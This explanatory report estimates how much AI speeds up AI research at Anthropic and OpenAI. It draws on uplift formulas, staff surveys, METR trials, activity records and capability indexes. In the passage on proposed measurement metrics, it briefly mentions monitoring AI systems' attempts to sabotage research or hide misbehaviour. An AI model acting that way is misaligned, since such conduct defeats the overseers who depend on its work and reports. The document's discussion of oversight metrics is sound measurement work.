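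With a fourfold uplift and no extra compute, research progress goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times faster.

Overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress, because part of it comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't enlarge. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to training compute. To match those shares, suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and better algorithms make it nine times as efficient. Effective compute then triples three times, twice from algorithms and once from training compute. With a fourfold uplift, algorithms supply 4.3 triplings (2 × 2.15) and training compute still supplies one. The total is 5.3 triplings instead of 3, so AI progresses about 1.75 times as fast.

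The same steps can start from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. That increase gives an uplift of 2.8, which makes research progress about 1.8 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. With Rush's discounts, the uplift is 1.6, which makes research progress 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 times as fast. The effect shrinks at every step because writing code is only part of research labour, labour is only part of what research needs, and research is only part of what makes models better.

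Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and the choice has a large effect. Greenblatt considers 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, with compute's exponent changing to keep the sum the same.

| Labour exponent | Research progress with fourfold uplift | AI progress with fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double research progress | Uplift needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.65 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
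| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 10 | 21 |

If a company's researchers worked four times faster, its rate of AI progress would already have doubled at an exponent of 0.7, but would have risen by about a third at 0.3. An outsider who saw only the speed of progress would therefore learn little about how much AI was helping researchers without also knowing how much research depends on compute.

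The last two columns show why a "2x" claim needs to specify what is doubling. Doubling research progress takes an uplift of about 3.5 on Greenblatt's preferred exponents, while doubling AI progress as a whole takes about 5.3. Kwa uses 3.5 for Anthropic's threshold, but that threshold is about how fast a model's overall capabilities improve, so 5.3 is the better match.

The two-thirds share for algorithms is also an assumption. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of software progress could shift by close to a factor of ten, and that much of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better data. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, algorithms supply only half of normal progress. Research then has to go three times as fast, which raises the uplift needed from 5.3 to 7.4.

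All of these figures are for a normal level of experiment compute. Tripling that compute would make research about 1.6 times faster (3^0.45) without any help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's formula to argue that extra experiment compute could account for more than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

### Working backwards from a doubling

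In November 2026, Cotra ran the calculation in the opposite direction. METR's central estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, and Cotra used this to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working.

If AI caused the doubling by improving methods, and training compute kept growing as before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Cotra then assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, each with an exponent of one half. When compute is unchanged, research progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

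Greenblatt's 5.3 falls in this range, but this is weak confirmation because the methods are nearly the same and Greenblatt helped Cotra with the modelling.

Cotra then accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, which Greenblatt's formula leaves out. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips, which kept progress roughly steady. A company that suddenly moves faster reaches the harder ideas sooner, but its human workforce grows no faster than before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, the necessary uplift is perhaps 10.

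A hypothetical example shows how the adjustment works. Suppose methods normally become three times as efficient each year, and each tripling doubles the research effort needed for the next. A company whose methods improve at 2.5 times the normal pace would at first need an uplift of 6.25 (2.5 squared). After four months, it is half a tripling further along than it would have been, so further progress is about 1.4 times as hard (the square root of 2). It now needs about 3.5 times the normal research effort (2.5 × 1.4), which means an uplift of 12.5 (3.5 squared, before rounding). If it kept up this pace for a full year, it would need an uplift of 50. Estimating uplift from a speed-up in progress therefore requires knowing how long the speed-up has lasted as well as how large it is.

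Working backwards also magnifies errors, because it raises numbers to powers. The forward calculation takes a root, or something close to one, at each step, so a factor of two in the amount of useful code changes the estimate of research progress by only about 20%. In the backward calculation, if algorithms supply two-thirds of progress and labour has an exponent of one half, METR's range of about 1.3 to 3 becomes an uplift of 2 to 16, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. That range supports Cotra's description of the figure of 10 as very uncertain.

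Cotra offers one piece of evidence for the estimate, which is that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. However, staff answers to such questions vary widely depending on what people take "uplift" to mean.

The gap between this figure and Kwa's 2.5 is large, and part of it must be due to timing, since Anthropic's models improved between the spring and the autumn. But with half of research time spent on coding, faster coding alone would give a tenfold uplift only if code output rose 100-fold. If code output had instead doubled again to 16 times the old level, a tenfold uplift would also require AI to make the rest of researchers' work, including thinking and reading, about six times faster. That is a much bolder claim than saying that AI writes most of the code. The gap would be smaller if labour counted for more than half in research,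 or if compute had caused part of the doubling.

The forward method's record is also imperfect. Under Greenblatt's formula, Redwood Research's April guess of 1.55 for uplift implies AI progress about 1.2 times as fast as normal. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's central estimate is right, either AI was helping researchers much more than Redwood guessed, or something else was speeding up progress.

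### Anthropic's fortyfold figure

Anthropic has implied that doubling overall progress would take far more uplift than any of these calculations suggest. When it published its survey result for Mythos Preview in April, an uplift of 4, it estimated that a doubling through staff productivity would need an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40. Greenblatt puts the required uplift at about 5 and understands that the AI Futures Project's model would give about 8.

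With Greenblatt's preferred exponents, a 40-fold uplift would make AI progress more than five times as fast, although 40 is beyond the range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula. The uplift would only double the pace of progress if the labour exponent were about 0.25. This is a little below the lowest value Greenblatt finds plausible, so Anthropic's figure is high but not absurd. The figure would also be easier to defend if Anthropic meant a doubling that lasts a year or more, during which ideas keep getting harder to find. Anthropic has not published the model behind the figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it assumed a low exponent or a lasting doubling.

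Redwood Research suggests a simpler explanation, that the survey's figure of 4 never measured researcher uplift in the strict sense. If the true uplift in April was 1.55, ten times that is about 15, which falls between the 5.3 and the 21 in the table of exponents. Much of Anthropic's disagreement with Greenblatt would then come from how staff understood the survey question.

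## Surveys, trials and activity records in AI companies

Companies and outside researchers have used staff surveys, controlled trials and counts of what staff and their AI agents do to estimate how much AI speeds up research. The results range from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 12 times. They differ partly because AI improved a great deal between the earliest measurement and the latest, and partly because the studies used different methods.

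### Staff estimates

In late 2024, the AI 2027 forecasters asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress at their company. The answers centred on a factor of about 1.15. The forecasters suspected this was too high, because at least two people seemed to confuse a speed-up in their own work with a speed-up in the company's progress, which also depends on compute. Another researcher they spoke to put the factor at 2.

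Later estimates were higher:

| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Four researchers at leading AI companies | Speed of their company's algorithmic progress | About 1.15 |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 Anthropic staff, about Opus 4.5 | Their own productivity | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers, surveyed by METR | Value of their own work | Medians from 1.4 to 2 |
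| February to April 2026 | The same 349 people | Speed of their own work | Median 3 |
| April 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff, about Mythos Preview | Their own productivity | 4 |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff, informally, about internal models | Researcher uplift | About 12 |

The first row is about a company's progress and the others are about people's work, so it isn't comparable with them. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, progress that is 1.15 times as fast implies a researcher uplift of about 1.3. The people METR surveyed in 2026 gave the same figure for March 2025. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both numbers are guesses.

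The 349 people in METR's survey included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. On the question that covered several dates, their median estimate of the gain in value rose from 1.3 for March 2025 to 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR found many of the respondents through the code-sharing site GitHub, university directories and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more willing than others to take a long survey about it.

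METR asked about value in several ways to check whether people's answers were consistent. For example, someone who says they would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should also say that their work that month would have been worth half as much without it. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR also reviewed the seven people who claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

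METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may do work that AI helps with less, or they may have overreacted to METR's earlier research on how badly people judge such gains. METR thinks it more likely that knowing about this research made its staff more accurate, which would mean the other groups overestimated their gains.

Anthropic's surveys have had more serious problems. The METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the LessWrong user Wunan, suspected that the Opus 4.5 figures in the table, which came from heavy users of the model, were inflated. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic used another staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because too few people had taken part, the answer options were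 too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. A survey that covers only whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect such a speed-up.

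The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview came from a larger group, but Anthropic collected it through a Slack poll. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how much AI speeds up the work they now do, which includes tasks they would have skipped without it. In May 2026, METR recommended that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, survey enough people, and question managers or staff who study productivity, who may judge more soberly than people rating themselves.

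The figure of 12 is weaker evidence than any of these surveys because it is reported without the question asked, the sample size or the date of collection. But it is the only staff estimate for the models that Anthropic was using internally in autumn 2026, so anyone who sets it aside has to rely on figures for older models.

### METR's developer trial

METR knows of only one study that compared people's beliefs about their gains from AI with a measurement of the same gains, its own early 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took about 20% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

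Random assignment makes the trial much stronger evidence than a survey. When developers choose when to use AI, they may use it on easier tasks, and a comparison of finishing times would then overstate how much AI helps. In the trial, random assignment spread easy and hard tasks across both conditions.

The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who already knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. The misjudgment matters more today, because surveys still rely on the same kind of judgment. The developers thought that tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI when they really took 1.2 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff had overestimated theirs by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really have been about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with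 much better tools, but even an error of this size would not eliminate the gain.

METR tried to repeat the trial in late 2025. In the raw results, tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first trial, and about 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect, but METR had reason to think that they understated the speed-up.

Developers had become unwilling to work without AI. One told METR (2026) that working the old way was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, in case METR randomly assigned them to be done without AI. AI saves the most time on tasks like these, so leaving them out lowers the measured gain. Suppose AI saves no time on half of a developer's tasks and 90% of the time on the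 other half. If the developer submits only the first half, even a perfectly run trial will find that AI has no effect.

Many developers now had several AI agents working on different tasks at once, which also complicated any measure based on time per task (METR, 2026). If a developer spends two hours supervising agents on three tasks, each task takes two hours by the clock, but the developer has spent an average of only 40 minutes on each.

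METR has since tried other approaches. In one, a researcher analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to see whether such transcripts could replace a trial. The transcripts show what people and agents did together, but not which of those tasks people would have done without the agent, so the method can only put an upper limit on the productivity gain.

In METR's fixed-task pilot of November 2026, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. The pilot avoided both problems that spoiled the repeat trial. Nobody had to work without AI, and participants couldn't hold back the tasks best suited to AI because they were all given the same one. METR also counted only hours of active human work, which excluded time that agents spent working alone.

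The pilot had no group without AI, but in principle METR could compare each new model with the one before and multiply the results, as statisticians link yearly price changes to compare prices decades apart. To estimate the effect relative to no AI, METR would still need one comparison between an early model and no AI. The estimate would also be valid only for tasks like the one in the pilot, making a program run faster, where success can be measured by timing the program.

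### OpenAI's activity records

A company can also count what happens during its normal work. This avoids both faulty memories and artificial tasks, but most things that are easy to count measure research progress only indirectly. The most detailed records come from two OpenAI reports with the main title *Research acceleration*, published in September and November 2026.

It helps to separate inputs, activities and outputs. An input is a resource a company uses up, such as money or computation. An activity is something staff or agents do with inputs, such as writing code. An output is a result the company wants for its own sake, which in AI research means a better model or knowledge of how to build one.

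| Record | What OpenAI reported | Type | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | 3.1 workdays per human workday in August, 5.7 per researcher per day in October | Input | Agents taking longer over the same work |
| Median spending on agents | Over $600 per researcher per day in August, $2,400 in October | Input | Agents using more computation for each task |
| Code per researcher | Rising | Activity | Longer code for the same function |
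| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest on record in August | Activity | More compute |
| Tasks of two to four hours finished unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October | Output of the agents, but not of research as a whole | Researchers choosing more suitable tasks |

OpenAI sorts its records differently. Its November report lists lines of code and experiments as outputs, alongside its score on a capabilities index. Of these, only the index measures what the research is meant to produce. Researchers do produce code and experiments, but these are useful only if they lead to better models, and a failed experiment counts as much as a successful one.

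Agent runtime is the easiest record to misread. OpenAI adds up the hours agents run and divides by eight to get workdays. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the August figure means 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, and the total includes agents started by other agents. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build infrastructure as "researchers". Until June 2026, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

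A survey within the same company suggests how much this runtime is worth. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. A team of ten would then be about as well off with six people and the agents as with ten people and no agents, which implies a parallel labour acceleration of about 1.7. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the 5.7 agent workdays per researcher would make the figure 6.7. The 1.7 has the usual faults of a staff estimate, and it would understate the full benefit if people assumed that they would keep some older agents. Even so, the people who use the agents seem to value an agent's day at a small fraction of their own.

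Spending has grown even faster than runtime. The investor Tunguz puts the median at $14 per researcher per day in late March, which would make the October figure about 170 times as high. Nobody suggests that research sped up by nearly that much. The top tenth of users by spending were already above $7,000 a day in August. These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may differ from what the computation costs OpenAI. They show that researchers find agents worth using when someone else pays, but they don't show much about how much the researchers gain.

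Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI study of how companies use ChatGPT, published in August 2026, found no significant association between employees' use of AI and revenue per employee. This is further evidence that heavy use is a poor guide to results, but it does not show that AI was useless to those companies, because revenue depends on many other things and responds slowly.

Counts of code and experiments are a step closer to measuring progress. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were contributing code faster, but it showed the increase only in a chart, so the calculation applied to Anthropic's eightfold rise can't be repeated here. OpenAI's figures would also need the same discounts for padding and low-value code. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The number rose as use of Codex, OpenAI's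 coding agent, spread, but OpenAI noted that it had also acquired much more compute.

Total chip use can stay steady even when the work done on the chips changes a lot. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class, the newest, fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models onto the chips and made up about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed.

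### What the task success rates measure

OpenAI's most informative figures cover the tasks that researchers hand to agents. Between March and October, the share that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Unlike runtime or spending, these figures don't rise when agents work longer but achieve nothing.

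These success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix changed. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If a researcher delegated equal numbers of these two kinds of task, agents would succeed at 52% of them. If the researcher then switched to four checks for every programming task, the rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. A change in the mix could also hide improvement. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks over the year, and if these were harder than earlier tasks of the same length, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

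The scoring method adds more uncertainty. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out cases with unclear outcomes. The human completion times were also estimates. In that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so a success rate that includes tasks completed with human help would be considerably higher than one for agents working alone.

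A 46% success rate also means that someone has to find and then repair or redo the 54% of tasks that fail. Tunguz compares the agents to extra factory shifts that produce 50% scrap. How much time they save depends on how quickly a researcher can tell good work from bad, which is harder with an analysis that looks plausible but is wrong than with a program that either runs or crashes. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment.

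OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of progress to match these records. Its reasons fit the production functions with an elasticity below 1. Before a new idea reaches a finished model, researchers must design it, build the code to test it at scale, catch the bugs and fit it into a large training run, and a failure at any step can hold up the rest. As agents speed up some steps, the steps that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace of progress. Compute may also become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

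The records suggest where that bottleneck now is. OpenAI sorted its agents' 2026 output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. Technical help grew a lot. Attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents are evidently removing such delays, while people still choose the direction of research. This may be starting to change. Staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

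### The metrics proposed in March 2026

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers, including several of the missing numbers. They argue that no single metric is reliable and that companies should track several with different weaknesses.

Compute efficiency is the most direct measure of progress on the list. It measures algorithmic progress by the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test. This is an output in the strict sense, but it does not show whether the better methods came from AI, from people or from a larger supply of chips for experiments.

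Chan and colleagues suggest that software should record how researchers divide their time. Kwa's estimate of uplift depended heavily on the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. It is too late to record that share, but time records could show how it is changing now. Chan and colleagues also propose trials that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same tasks. If AI alone did as well as people with AI on a task, the people would be adding nothing to it.

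The list includes the number of researchers and the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. If AI replaces people, the number of researchers should fall and the capital share should rise. Both measures are easy to calculate but ambiguous. A company that buys more chips for ordinary training runs also raises its capital share, and a company whose AI makes each researcher more valuable might hire more of them. Chan and colleagues therefore also want companies to report how they divide compute among activities, since automation should shift compute towards running AI models inside the company.

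About half of the metrics concern oversight, which the uplift figures do not measure. One is the proportion of AI-generated code and analysis found to have defects, grouped by how carefully people had reviewed it. This would also improve estimates of uplift, because a count of lines overstates the value of code that later needs repair. Others cover the use of AI in major decisions, the actions AI systems may take without approval, and their attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues also recommend comparing safety research with capabilities research, since a single company-wide multiplier could hide that AI was speeding up only one of them. They suggest that companies report commercially sensitive metrics, such as the capital share, confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals.

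Companies have since begun to publish some of this information. OpenAI's November report covers how researchers spend their time and compares the cost of agents with that of staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the company's oversight of AI agents, its division of compute and the share of its AI research and development that AI leads. That share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the human working time involved and relies partly on Claude to rate who led the work. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can check such figures.

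## Whether AI or compute sped up Anthropic's progress

A capabilities index is closer to what a research multiplier should describe than staff surveys or activity records are, because it measures the models themselves rather than the work that goes into improving them. In autumn 2026 METR used such an index and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. No other measurement of this kind is better documented. The doubling has reasonable support, but its cause is much harder to establish, because a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to give them more compute as well.

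### How a capabilities index works

An index combines many tests of different difficulty. If some models take both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the hard one is, so every model can go on a single scale.

The usual method, item response theory, comes from the scoring of school examinations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets it out for a mathematics index that Epoch scaled to match the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its general measure:

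p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. Software estimates θ, b and a together so that the predicted chances fit the actual results as well as possible.

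Suppose a is 0.2 for some question, with ability measured in index points. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. A model ten points above that difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a model twenty points above it succeeds 98% of the time. The two ten-point steps count as equal on the index because each multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4.

The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, not a percentage of human ability, a share of jobs or a factor of efficiency. The scores can't be read as ratios either. GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 15 °C isn't 50% hotter than 10 °C. One-point differences are also small compared with the uncertainty.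 Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, so these scores don't show which is better.

To measure acceleration, researchers fit one line to the scores from an earlier period and another to recent scores, then divide the slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year recently / points gained per year earlier

The size of a point cancels out, so the ratio would be the same if Epoch had scored the two reference models 0 and 1,000. But Lewis's objection about interval scales still applies, because the ratio depends on a point being worth the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The best public score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step) appeared in September 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since. If each earlier point counted as 2.3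 later ones, every model would keep its rank but there would be no acceleration.

That choice of scale looks less arbitrary because METR's time horizon, plotted on a logarithmic scale, also began to rise faster in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that acceleration at 40%, compared with 90% for ECI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Lorica's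 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower, because it covers only well-specified tasks and compares recent progress with an average over 19 months.

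The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons for that drop. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

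Epoch's public scores for Claude models show how easily such a ratio changes. The table splits the scores at Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and each line runs through the scores of just two models.

| Start of the earlier period | Earlier pace | Acceleration if the recent period ends at Fable 5 (June 2026) | Acceleration if it ends at Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 12.9 points a year | 1.7 | 1.4 |
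| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 8.6 points a year | 2.6 | 2.1 |

METR's lines use more models and are less fragile than these, but moving the end of the recent period by six weeks lowers the ratio from 1.7 to 1.4, and dropping the first year of the earlier period raises it to 2.6. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate might be too high. It also notes that Anthropic's models are now close to the top of many of the tests. Unreleased models, however, strengthen the case for acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and without them the record could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying pace.

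METR also estimated that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it called this guess substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the 80%, most of the effect must come from AI helping researchers rather than replacing them.

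### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR listed the main categories of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

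That is a sensible reason to withhold a training method, but much of the redacted material concerns what caused the faster progress. Outsiders can compare the claim of faster progress with public test scores, but they have no similar way to check the 80% figure because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is responsible. An estimate of algorithmic progress would also show how much faster Anthropic's methods were improving, separately from its use of chips.

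Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. The 80% figure is best read as the opinion of a few well-informed people. They also had some reason to be careful with Anthropic, since METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

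### The public record and earlier forecasts

In April 2026, Epoch tested for acceleration on four measures of capability. It fitted eight curves to the early data for each, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures: ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines fitted them best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the rate of growth.

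The fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, had not accelerated. WeirdML is a set of machine learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch had little WeirdML data from before reasoning models, but it also suggests that developers may not have trained models for these conditions. The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

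AI assistance is very unlikely to have caused this earlier acceleration, a near-doubling that began in 2024. Late that year, researchers at leading companies estimated that AI sped up their company's algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.15. New training methods and more computation per answer are much more likely causes. A similar change in late 2025 could be mistaken for AI speeding up its own development.

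Since then, the best public scores have risen at a nearly constant rate. They gained 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5 in June 2026. The industry's public scores up to that point therefore show no second acceleration to match Anthropic's.

Anthropic's progress sped up partly because it was catching up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 when Anthropic released it, while Fable 5 was slightly ahead of every other public model. To overtake the leaders, a company must improve faster than they do for a time, even if they aren't speeding up. Unreleased models may explain some of the rest of the speedup. OpenAI has its own index, OpenAI ECI, but scores from two companies' indexes are comparable only if both use the same tests and treat unreleased models the same way.

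METR's estimate was well above Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, so METR's estimate was less surprising to anyone who had read that report.

METR's 2025 pilot survey is harder to compare because METR asked about a threefold acceleration over the pace of 2018 to 2024, while its baseline for Anthropic begins in March 2024, just before ECI sped up by 90%. Two successive speed-ups of 1.9 multiply to 3.6, which is more than threefold. That would not settle the survey question, which was about effective compute, because nobody has shown that an ECI point always corresponds to the same factor of effective compute. The faster pace would also have to last two years.

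The forecasters predicted the source of the speed-up more accurately. METR reported that both superforecasters and experts thought physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to accelerate. Evidence that AI could outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects would have raised the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, but left the experts' almost unchanged at 20.5%.

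### Tadepalli's objection

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. In a late November post, Tadepalli argues that experiment compute explains much of the speedup that METR attributed to AI.

The argument starts from Greenblatt's formula, in which research progress is labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as fast. They now have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip is more useful to them. In the formula, the benefit of a little more compute is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55. A company that spends sensibly will keep adding compute until the benefit falls back to the price. If the price has not changed, that happens when labour and compute are back in their old ratio, so compute also grows K times:

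research progress = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli divides METR's 80% in this proportion, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The remaining 20% comes from the factors that METR had already separated from AI.

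The difference between 80% and 44% is large. If progress is 1.9 times its old pace, the acceleration is the extra 0.9. AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old one if it accounts for 80% of that acceleration, and to about 1.4 times if it accounts for 44%.

The objection also lowers the estimate of how much faster Anthropic's researchers are working. Cotra's figure of ten starts from the assumption that extra compute played no part, in which case doubling or tripling the pace of research takes an uplift of 4 to 9. If compute rises along with labour, an uplift of 2 to 3 is enough, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from Anthropic's code output, so the two methods' results are much closer.

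Remarks by Anthropic's staff to METR fit the idea. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". People in that position would want more chips, but the remarks don't show how many they got.

The weakest assumption is the constant price. A company can get more compute for experiments by buying chips, which are scarce, or by taking them from training and from paying customers. Either way, each further addition is likely to cost more than the last, so the company will stop before compute has grown K times. Let ε (epsilon) be the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the cost of additional compute rises each time experiment compute doubles. The same reasoning then gives

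AI's share of the combined gain = (0.55 + ε) / (1 + ε)

| Rise in the cost of additional compute with each doubling | Split between AI and compute | AI's share of Anthropic's whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 to 45 | 44% |
| 15% | 63 to 37 | 50% |
| 50% | 72 to 28 | 57% |
| 100% | 78 to 22 | 62% |
| 150% | 81 to 19 | 64% |

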